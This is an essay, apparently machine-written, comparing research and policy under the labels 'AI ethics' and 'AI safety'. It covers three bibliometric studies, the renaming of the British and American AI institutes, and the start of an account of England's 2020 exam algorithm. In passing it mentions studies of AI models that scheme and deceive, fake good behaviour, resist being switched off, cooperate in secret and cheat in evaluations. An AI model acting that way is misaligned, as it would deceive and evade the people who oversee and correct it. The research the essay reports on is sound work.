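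Opponents of regulation had begun to treat AI safety as a conspiracy. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of online attacks after Coxon's resignation, many of which accused people who warned about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston found industry insiders and political groups promoting the attacks. Critics on the left had pushed for more regulation by charging that talk of extinction serves hidden interests, and people who wanted less regulation were now making the same charge.

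By then the picture of two camps was badly out of date. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, described a range of competing voices, and Gage sorted them into six factions. Members of one faction, which she calls the AI populists, care more about who holds power than about predicting what AI will become. They treat surveillance, deepfakes and job losses as harms in themselves and as a way to recruit people to a larger fight over wealth. Their main tactic is to oppose new data centres. Gage judged that the safety, ethics and populist camps all lacked power in the White House.

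She also listed what each faction meant by "safety". People in AI safety meant preventing extinction, people in AI ethics meant preventing bias and discrimination, and supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement meant protecting children. The technology industry's right wing saw the word as a disguise for regulatory capture. A politician could therefore appeal to three of these groups that autumn by promising "AI safety" without saying what the law would do.

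## Three counts of what research under each label studies

Anyone counting the research under "AI ethics" and "AI safety" has to decide where one stops and the other starts. Three teams published such counts between December 2025 and November 2026. They looked at who works with whom, which dangers each field studies, and what evidence it relies on. All three worked mainly from titles and abstracts, but they divided the two fields differently, and this substantially affected their results.

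### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know whether people in the two fields work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, mostly on machine learning and language processing, published between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that used at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". Many unrelated papers also use such words, so they used a language model to discard those whose main subject was neither field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

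A paper counted as pure safety if it had only safety terms, pure ethics if it had only ethics terms, and mixed if it had both. Of the papers, 2,874 were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics and only 609 were mixed. Mixing was more common among people, with 51 per cent of the 4,564 who had written at least two of the papers counted as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a link between any two of these people who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1 per cent of links stayed within one camp. Among links involving a safety researcher the figure was 73.5 per cent, and among links involving an ethics researcher it was 68.2 per cent. It seems odd that the overall figure is higher than both. A small invented network with twelve links shows how this can happen:

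| Links counted | Within a camp | Between camps | Share within |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Links involving a safety researcher | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Links involving an ethics researcher | 4 | 2 | 67% |

The two links between camps count once in the first row but in full against each camp in the rows below, so the overall figure is not an average of the other two.

The published percentages also imply that 46.9 per cent of links were within safety, 36.2 per cent within ethics and 16.9 per cent between them. These add up to 100, so there was no third group, even though half the people were mixed. The mixed authors must have been placed in one camp or the other, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how. Every link between camps must involve a mixed author, because someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot share a paper with someone who has written only pure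 ethics papers. It is therefore safer to read the 83.1 per cent of links within camps as collaboration between people who lean the same way, although Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaboration between people who work exclusively on one subject. The 2026 conference version of *Mind the Gap!* links to the code and data, so others can find out how the sorting worked.

If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about half the links would still have been within one, so 83 per cent is high. But some of the excess comes from the method, which labels people by the terms in their papers, including the papers that link them. Writing a paper together therefore makes two people more likely to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also removes the similarity that shared papers create, so the check cannot measure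 how much that similarity matters. Labelling each pair using only the papers they did not write together would be a better test.

Two further findings are weaker than they first appear. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps, and they take this as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of it would be expected in any network with a few very prolific authors. They also found that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels. But the figure was only 15.0 per cent for ethics–ethics pairs, compared with 23.6 per cent for safety–safety pairs. On this measure, ethics researchers are scattered, and slightly further from one another than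 from safety researchers.

### Which dangers each field writes about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted papers by where they came from. Their 1,770 ethics papers were everything published since 2018 at the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety had no comparable conference, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and a number of individual researchers. Many of these papers had never appeared at a conference, so the collection includes company research that the other two counts miss.

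One of the two authors then read all 3,550 titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each up to three risks from a prepared list. In the ethics papers, bias in automated decisions came up 843 times, followed by a lack of good ways to measure fairness, at 319. The safety papers were spread more evenly across the risks, and many dealt with ordinary engineering. Their most common risk was a poor choice of model design, at 282. More alarming subjects were rarer. Instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, came up 120 times, AI that improves itself 37 times, and help with designing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons 21 times.

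Neither field had paid much attention to how chatbots affect people's state of mind. In the ethics papers, emotional dependence on AI came up 17 times and psychosis or suicidal thoughts 5 times. The collection stopped in July 2025, so it would miss any later increase in interest.

Some risks appeared almost entirely in one group of papers. Only the ethics papers dealt much with software that manages workers, data collected without consent, unequal environmental damage, or people's inability to contest an automated decision. The safety papers contained almost all the work on outsiders who tamper with an AI agent's reward, agents that secretly cooperate, and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer.

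Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven concerns that the fields shared: systems nobody can explain, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks (standard tests of what a system can do), weak governance, undisclosed training data, conditions that change after training, and malicious use. Researchers who shared a concern could still have different aims. If a program decides which pupils get a place on a course, someone in AI ethics wants an explanation that a rejected pupil can use to challenge the decision, while someone in AI safety is more likely to want one that lets engineers find faults before anyone uses the program. The fields also used different methods, as ethics researchers often involved the people a system affects and safety researchers almost never did.

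Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested whether the fields were growing more alike by converting each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how close the lists were. The two collections became more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. Safety researchers may be taking up social questions, but there are other possible explanations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. Both fields have also turned to studying language models, which would make their vocabularies more similar regardless of their views on harm.

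Their design probably makes the fields look more distinct than they are. They left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer strand that brings social science into safety research, because they found the term's scope unclear. Those papers are among the most likely to fall between the two fields. One reader also made all the judgements about risks, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed.

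### Four ways of dealing with the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which people in the two fields deal with their differences:

- In radical confrontation, they try to discredit the other side. This can reveal whose evidence carries authority and why, but it often sinks into personal attacks that drive newcomers away.
- In disengagement, they refuse to discuss the disagreement, perhaps by saying that they would rather get on with technical work. Caricatures of each side then go unchallenged.
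- In compartmentalised coexistence, they share conferences and panels but split the work, on the principle of "you handle fairness, we handle alignment". The 2016 paper on concrete safety problems, which endorsed work on fairness and then left it to others, fits this description. Problems that belong to both fields can get lost.
- In critical bridging, they set out where they disagree and look for problems they can work on together.

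Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging. They concentrate on shared problems and leave aside how to connect the two communities or their worldviews, which they say would take extensive sociological and anthropological research. One candidate for joint work is a test, proposed by Roytburg and Miller, that a model passes only if it both resists manipulation and treats groups fairly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that confrontation may be better where compromise would let a company pass off weak measures as ethics or safety. They didn't count how many people behave in each way, so their list describes kinds of behaviour but not how common each one is.

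### The growth of safety research and the evidence it uses

The largest count, by Silva and Oduro, covered 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. A second reading removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a side issue, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

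The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of those accepted, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, but their number rose from 318 to 1,213 because the conferences were growing. These figures are little evidence that safety research crowded ethics out of the conferences, though ethics might have grown faster without it.

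In 2025 safety passed ethics by only 69 papers, and that lead is uncertain. Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat the work, and after correcting for chance, the two models agreed only moderately about which papers treated the subject as a side issue. Safety's lead at the machine-learning and language conferences, 1,255 papers to 836, is much more certain.

Silva and Oduro also recorded the methods and evidence that each abstract mentioned. A paper could use several kinds.

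| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| The internal workings of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |

The last row bears most directly on Selwyn's complaint. About 17 safety papers and 200 ethics papers drew on a system already in use. The share was six times as high among ethics papers, but still below one in twenty, even though the field took off with studies of commercial products. Under either label, researchers at these conferences rarely study what happened when a school, hospital or employer installed a program.

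Machine learning conferences tend to reward new methods, so some of the missing work probably appears elsewhere. The 2019 study of the American health program, for example, appeared in a journal and would not have counted. An abstract may also leave out a deployed system that the full paper discusses. Even so, much of the technical research on both subjects appears at these conferences.

Silva and Oduro tied the main topic of only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, to catastrophic risk. Fourteen of these were about scheming and deception by AI systems, eleven tested for dangerous capabilities, two were about controlling models that might be working against their makers, and one was about biological risk. By contrast, 72 per cent of safety papers were about interpreting models, attacking them to find faults, or training them to behave as intended.

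But the count of 28 does not measure how many papers were written because of such fears, since each paper had only one main topic. A study that examined a model's internal workings to catch deception would count as interpretation. Companies and government institutes also publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities outside conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, which includes papers from laboratories, has 33 papers on models that fake good behaviour and 34 on agents that resist being switched off.

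### Why so few papers study people

In 2026, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people working on AI safety or ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about the shortage of research with human participants, from laboratory experiments to fieldwork. Respondents with technical, social and policy backgrounds all valued such research more than they practised it. They were especially keen on studies in real settings.

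Time was the greatest obstacle, followed by money and access to participants. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under a thousand dollars. Another had to abandon a planned $300,000 study of people working with AI after losing a grant. Some supervisors discouraged such work, and a woman in a theoretical group avoided it because she expected colleagues to dismiss it as "woman" research. A policy manager at a non-profit said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet".

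Attitudes mattered as well as resources. Technical researchers saw less advantage in human studies than researchers with a social-science approach did, and they collaborated least across disciplines. Some distrusted interviews with small groups. Their concern about quality was reasonable, since other interviewees also complained of badly designed experiments, and Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", where researchers add a few participants to make weak work look well grounded. Reluctance is probably greater in the wider field than in this sample, because most participants came through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, and people hostile to human studies had little reason to volunteer for an interview.

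### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

Silva and Oduro designed their count to test an argument about race. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all humanity. Europeans defined this figure against Black and Indigenous people, whom they cast as less than human to justify slavery and colonialism. A field that promises to protect humanity therefore has to decide whose suffering to treat as a catastrophe rather than only as bias. Silva and Oduro argue that anti-Blackness has been catastrophic by any reasonable standard, and that AI safety excludes it because of who suffers rather than how severe the suffering is.

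They made three predictions and stated what would prove each wrong. The first was that research on racial harm would not spread through the mainstream conferences the way safety research did. The second was that safety researchers would measure models instead of gathering evidence from people and institutions, the method others had used to document harm to Black communities. The third was that researchers would describe racial harm as bias and not as a safety problem, even when a safety measure caused it.

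All three predictions held. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 55 per cent appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5 per cent of all the papers. Three of the 254 used the language of safety to describe the harm. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities.

The most persuasive evidence concerns harm caused by safety measures. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave well, disadvantaged speakers of African American English. The papers presented these results as ethics, so an engineer who read only the safety literature could easily miss a serious side effect of the field's own tools.

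Silva and Oduro concede that their sorting rules partly guarantee the separation between the two classes. They placed work on social bias in language models under ethics unless its authors treated it mainly as a safety problem with advanced models. They say they rely instead on three measures that do not depend on the class labels. Two of these, the words that authors used for racial harm and the conferences where they published, hold up well. The third, how seldom safety papers mention race, does depend on the labels, because the rule had already moved most papers about bias out of the safety class.

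Nearly nine in ten safety abstracts mention no harm to any people or social group, so they would rarely name Black people even if their authors had no particular blind spot about race. Silva and Oduro see this as part of the problem, since Wynter criticises the abstraction of a "humanity" with no actual people in it. The figures fit their account, but they also fit a simple division of labour, and they cannot show that the field's intellectual origins caused the gap. The reason may not matter much to someone whom a filter silences, especially if a company acts only on risks that its safety team measures.

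Silva and Oduro do not present AI ethics as a model, since only 77 ethics papers, or 1.8 per cent, named Black or African-diaspora communities. They also worry that readers will take their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into AI safety on that field's existing terms.

### How the sorting rules shape the results

Silva and Oduro found that 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention harm to people, against 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. They counted an abstract as mentioning harm only if it referred to harm that AI causes to people or social groups. A general reference to "harmful content" was not enough, and neither was catastrophic risk alone, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could be counted as mentioning no harm to people.

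The rule is sensible because "harmful content" describes what a model produces and leaves open whether anyone suffers from it. Still, the rule excludes the phrases that safety researchers most naturally use. The ethics figure is high partly because Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harm to people and groups, so it is perhaps more surprising that 22 per cent of ethics abstracts mention no such harm. The gap between the fields is probably real, but a looser rule would make it smaller.

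Definitions also affect which papers count as safety. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that appeared in both collections. They agreed with 81.1 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27.3 per cent of their safety labels. They placed most of the remaining papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety under reliability or general machine learning.

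Most of this disagreement is over how to classify research on making ordinary programs dependable. Roytburg and Miller would probably count a study of whether a car's camera still recognises a stop sign in fog as safety, while Silva and Oduro would call it reliability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's classification would depend on where the study came from. As a result, ethics and safety are almost equal in size in Roytburg and Miller's count, while ethics is nearly twice as large in Silva and Oduro's.

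The same choice may exaggerate how fast safety grew. Silva and Oduro count attempts to fool an image-recognition program as reliability, but attempts to fool a large language model as safety. A researcher who spent 2020 tricking image programs and 2025 tricking chatbots would be counted as having moved into AI safety, even with the same methods and motives. Some of the thirteenfold rise in safety's share must come from such moves, though readers cannot tell how much from the published figures.

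### Where the three counts agree

All three teams found a separation between AI ethics and AI safety research, each using different evidence. Roytburg and Miller found it in researchers' choice of co-authors, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh in the risks and methods that researchers in each field prefer. Silva and Oduro found it in where researchers publish, since only 63 of their 2,182 safety papers appeared at an ethics conference. Because these results do not all depend on the same definition of safety, they are more convincing together than any one is alone.

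The teams also found plenty of common ground, including seven concerns that both fields share and many authors whose work uses both vocabularies. People in the two fields therefore differ mostly in their habits and in whom they associate with. Those in AI safety also care about the present, and those in AI ethics have something to offer on how systems fail.

Selwyn complains that the terms are loosely defined. He is right about "safety", which two careful teams applied to very different sets of papers. He is less fair to "ethics" as researchers use it, because the same teams mostly agreed on which papers belonged under it, and most ethics abstracts mention the harm to people that he wants others to name. But a term can be clear to researchers and still be vague to a head teacher choosing software.

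## How governments widened and then narrowed "AI safety"

When Britain and the United States founded institutes for "AI safety" in 2023, they used the term in a fairly broad sense, telling the institutes to study bias and privacy as well as catastrophic risks. By the middle of 2025, new governments in both countries had renamed the institutes and removed bias from their remits.

### Harris's "full spectrum" and the first remits

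Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety in November 2023, with a narrow agenda. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government said it planned to focus on misuse, such as using AI to help carry out a biological or cyber-attack, and on losing control of advanced systems. It noted that other bodies, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, were already working on other harms.

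Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, offered a much wider definition the day before she attended the summit. In her *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she agreed that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity. She then described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased face recognition. She asked whether each of these harms was not existential for the person or family concerned. She argued that to define AI safety, governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

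She meant to change the definition of AI safety. Her office's background notes, archived by the American Presidency Project (2023), list "Defining AI Safety" first among the speech's goals. In her questions, she also applied the word "existential" to the ruin of one life as well as the end of humanity. That made the speech memorable, but she passed over a real difference, which is that extinction can't be reversed, while a court can release a wrongly imprisoned man.

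Harris also announced the American institute, which the Biden administration placed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* reported that researchers would use it to "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts", which covers concerns of both the AI safety and AI ethics camps. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), listed mitigating algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy among the institute's tasks.

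The British institute also had a wider remit than the summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for testing: how AI could help criminals and attackers, its effects on society, weaknesses in its safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included discrimination, psychological harm and loss of privacy. The government also suggested that the institute might develop ways to find bias in training data and help set up a process for the public to report harms from deployed systems.

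Both remits were narrower than they looked, because both institutes were to concentrate on *advanced* AI. A remit can cover every kind of harm and still leave out most of the systems that cause it. The British institute would have had little interest in a simple formula that ranked pupils unfairly, however much damage it did, because the formula was far from advanced. The institute also could not have stopped anyone from using it, because it was not a regulator. The government did not intend the institute to declare any system safe.

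### Objections from both directions

President Biden signed an executive order that combined protections in housing, work and education with technical rules for the most capable models. Within two weeks, Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, responded in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023). He granted that joining the two camps under one name was smart politics, but he feared that people who accepted the name would end up asking for less.

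He based this on *The First Civil Right*, Naomi Murakawa's history of American prisons. In the 1940s the Truman administration presented protecting Black Americans from white mobs as a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made "lawful" violence by the state look legitimate. Reformers worked to modernise the police instead of restraining them, and the prisons grew. Chen thought that campaigners against harmful AI could likewise end up only checking the audits. For example, parents who want a school to stop reading their children's messages might get only a certificate that the software reads every group's messages equally well.

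The analogy shows how a word could lead people to demand less, but not that this word would. Chen may also underrate audits. *Gender Shades*, an audit, did much to make face recognition controversial.

Others made the opposite objection, that a broad definition would weaken work on catastrophes. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quoted Yudkowsky, who wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' loan decisions fair, because different problems need different thinking. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, advised people worried about deepfakes to talk about deepfakes. Aguirre's main concern is extinction, but his advice is close to what Selwyn recommends.

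Albergotti compared the broad definition to putting America's workplace safety agency in charge of discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well, which is more than any single body could do. He also reported that a panel of the White House's AI advisory committee had discussed what "AI safety" should cover. One person who attended feared that conservatives would come to equate it with "woke AI", and that work on bioweapon risks would suffer as a result.

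Yudkowsky also guessed that people working on AI bias were broadening the word "safety" in order to stop efforts to prevent human extinction, which is the distraction argument in reverse.

Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti the opposite: academics and the trust-and-safety teams at technology companies had always used "safety" broadly, and the British were trying to restrict it. Both accounts are partly right. Amodei and colleagues had set privacy and fairness aside in 2016 as a different class of problem, which supports Yudkowsky, but companies' trust-and-safety teams had used the word for everyday harms online. Nelson also described the British institute as confined to technical issues with future systems. That description fits the summit better than the institute, which planned to test for systemic discrimination.

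### What "safe" meant in the Blueprint and in SB 1047

The White House published Nelson's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022 as non-binding guidance. Its first principle was "Safe and Effective Systems". SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models, was also about safety. The legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compared the bill with the Blueprint shortly before the veto.

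Under the Blueprint, a system is safe if its risks stay below an acceptable level in ordinary use. Its makers meet this standard by limiting the data they use, submitting to independent audits, and addressing discrimination and other unintended harm. Engineers apply roughly the same standard to a lift, which must carry its stated load without falling but need not withstand a deliberate attack.

SB 1047 was meant to keep certain AI models from causing mass casualties or enormous financial damage, including when malicious people used them in ways no ordinary customer does.

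Wang points out that a system could therefore be safe in one sense and not in the other. Suppose an essay-marking program gives lower marks to children who write in a regional dialect. SB 1047 would not have covered it, because it cannot cause mass casualties, but it fails the Blueprint's test. A chatbot that treats its ordinary users fairly might still show a determined attacker how to poison a water supply, and auditors who looked only at ordinary use could miss that.

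The guidance Selwyn quoted, that AI in schools should be "safe and effective", echoes the Blueprint's first principle. A school that bought a model because it was safe in SB 1047's sense would have no assurance that the model treated pupils fairly.

### "AI safety" as a boundary object

Rather than asking for a single definition, Wang argues in the essay that "AI safety" is a boundary object. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the concept of boundary objects in 1989. They defined such an object as "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" of the groups using it, yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity" (quoted in *Towards Reference Architectures for Trustworthy Collaborative Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2021).

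A school's attendance register is a simple example. A teacher uses it to see who is missing, a social worker to spot neglect, and an administrator to claim funding. All three can use it without agreeing on what an absence means.

Wang's main evidence is Biden's executive order, which used "safety" to cover civil rights, job losses, bioweapons and the monitoring of foreigners who train large models. Groups that would never have agreed on a definition could all find something in the order to support. Wang reads Harris's speech as an attempt to use the same looseness by asking whose safety the summit was about. Wang also warns that the looseness could serve national security. People worried about China and people worried about AI could both support limits on chip exports, even though a worse rivalry with China might make a catastrophe more likely.

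*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) describes the criticism that "boundary object" has become a catch-all for anything open to interpretation. If every vague word counts as a boundary object, calling "safety" one explains little.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), a paper on psychological words applied to AI agents, adds the stricter condition that groups sharing a genuine boundary object know they understand it differently. If each group wrongly believes that the others share its meaning, the object is "counterfeit". By this standard, "AI safety" was genuine among specialists, since Yudkowsky and Nelson knew how they disagreed. It may well have been counterfeit for a voter or head teacher who heard that the government had founded a safety institute and assumed it was checking the software in schools.

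Wang's account fits 2023 well. More than 280 organisations joined a consortium to help the American institute, presumably with quite different hopes for it. The account faced a harder test later, when the people in charge no longer wanted to cooperate.

### Britain changes "safety" to "security"

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the new American vice-president, JD Vance, said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The American institute's staff had not been invited, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025).

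Days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements could be true only if bias had never been much of a focus, as ministers later claimed. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

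The UK AI Safety Institute's founding documents don't support the word "always". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the institute's stated aim at launch was to explore all the risks, starting with "social harms like bias and misinformation". The institute also reported hiring Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts.

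Kyle may still have been right about where most of the institute's effort went. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that safety researchers often define their field broadly but choose their work by the narrow sense, and the institute may have done the same. If so, the renaming would have brought its official description closer to its actual work, but would also have removed a public commitment that critics could have held it to.

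The government continued some work on bias. Kyle wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was handling it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance. This was the separation Yudkowsky had asked for, but a programme that funds projects lacks the large team of scientists and the access to unreleased models that the institute had.

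Kyle also told the committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them, so loss of control stayed within the remit. Some harm to children did too, because a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make child sexual abuse images. This meaning of "security" left out children harmed by a school's use of a program that works as advertised.

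"Security" was not much more precise than "safety". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that "AI security" can refer to the implications of advanced AI for national security or to protecting AI systems from cyberattack. The British institute also used it to mean protecting the public from crime.

### The American institute and its partners

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security". The centre would be industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. Although it would test American companies' products, it would also defend those companies against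 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The change is clearest in a side-by-side comparison of the official descriptions. The earlier American wording comes from the institute's 2024 strategy, as summarised in ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

| Institute | Before renaming | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| British | "biased outputs and reasoning, impacts on democracy and trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination", alongside misuse and loss of control | "serious AI risks with security implications" |
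| American | Risks to "national security, public safety, and individual rights" | "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |

The word "demonstrable" seems designed to exclude speculation about AI escaping control, which the new American remit does not mention. But that requirement cannot explain why individual rights disappeared, because discrimination is about as demonstrable as any harm that AI does, and researchers had measured it in products on sale. The centre was to test for threats to national security, which do not include a hiring program discriminating against a woman.

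Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), at Harvard, saw a turn away from public accountability and reducing long-term risk, towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted praise for "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Anyone who cared mainly about tests for weapons and cyberattacks had reason to be relieved. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the centre had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, building on earlier agreements that officials had renegotiated to suit the commerce secretary's directives.

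The change affected outside researchers before the institute was renamed. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April 2025 that President Trump's instruction to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their partners. The next year, NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name and redirected its work towards measurement, innovation and adoption. Existing members could stay without reapplying, but only if they signed an amendment accepting the changes.

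One of the consortium's six new task groups still mentions bias in its title, "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations". The group aims to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security. None of the six is about civil rights or children.

Meanwhile the White House had given "bias" a different meaning. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in July 2025 Trump barred federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias, which his order defined to include diversity, equity and inclusion. The order attacked these efforts against discrimination as "an existential threat to reliable AI". Less than two years earlier, Harris had stretched the word "existential" to bring discrimination into AI safety.

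### How the predictions of 2023 and 2024 turned out

The person who warned Albergotti about "woke AI" foresaw this quite accurately, but a narrower definition may not have prevented it. Vance had dismissed worry about safety in general, and the American remit also dropped loss of control, the central fear of the people who wanted a narrow definition. The risks that both countries kept were those a defence or interior ministry would recognise.

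The American government removed discrimination from the institute's work before much of a bureaucracy could form. Chen was right to distrust the shared label, but he had expected a different problem, a bureaucracy that would audit AI for bias endlessly without challenging the companies' power.

Wang was right that "safety" worked as a boundary object, a loose word that let people cooperate, and national security was the easiest meaning to keep. But the looseness did not protect the weaker partners. Because nobody had fixed what "safety" included, a minister could drop part of it and say the work was unchanged.

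A tighter definition might not have saved that part either. The British government had listed discrimination by name in 2023, and Harris had described the harms about as plainly as Selwyn would want. Naming the harms put them on the agenda for a year or two, but neither institute had a legal duty to keep them there.

Australia still used the word "safety" when it announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, but a month later the international network of such institutes replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

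### "Super intelligence" in late 2026

In March 2026, NIST (2026) presented the American centre's priorities to its advisers. The list began with spreading AI through the economy and promoting American AI abroad. The other three priorities were tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries.

That autumn the government also replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported that Trump ordered the change as technology executives gathered to sign a voluntary framework for regulating themselves. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts called the new term more aspirational than accurate. It was also a strange choice for a government that had cut back on safety, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky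 had established "superintelligence" as the term for the kind of AI people should fear.

The centre also took its third name in three years. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties as of November 2026, which are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". They still cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. The staff's research is a little broader and includes work on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a problem close to the old worry about loss of control.

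The centre's duties do not include addressing discrimination or harm to children, though families had by then sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers. The government's new term, "super intelligence", presumably covers a program that accuses students of cheating, but nothing in the centre's remit would lead its staff to check how often the program accuses the wrong student.

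## England's 2020 exam grades set by algorithm

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England to slow the spread of covid-19. They included A levels, the exams taken at 18 that most English university offers depend on. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had to find another way to award about 718,000 A-level grades. Its statistical model lowered 39 per cent of the grades teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned the model four days after students received their results.

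### How the model turned rankings into grades

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), published on results day, explains the method. Teachers proposed the grade they thought each student would have got, then ranked all their students in the subject. Ofqual wanted the rankings because people are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades.

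The proposed grades were generous. If Ofqual had accepted them, the share of A*s (the top grade) would have risen from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Teachers told Ofqual that they had mostly predicted how a student would do on a good day. Some schools had also been more generous than others, which would have been unfair to students at the stricter ones.

Except in small classes, Ofqual therefore used the teachers' rankings but let each school's past results determine how many of each grade it could award. The exam boards carried out the calculation:

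1. They took the school's results in the subject over the previous three years.
2. They checked whether this year's students had done better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams English students take at 16, and adjusted the expected grades to match. National records showed how often students with similar GCSE results had gone on to get each A-level grade.
3. They reduced this adjustment if GCSE records were missing for some students.
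4. They gave the top grades to the students at the top of the teachers' ranking, and so on down.
5. They compared the national total for each grade with a national prediction and shifted the grade boundaries where the two differed, which moved the students closest to a boundary first.

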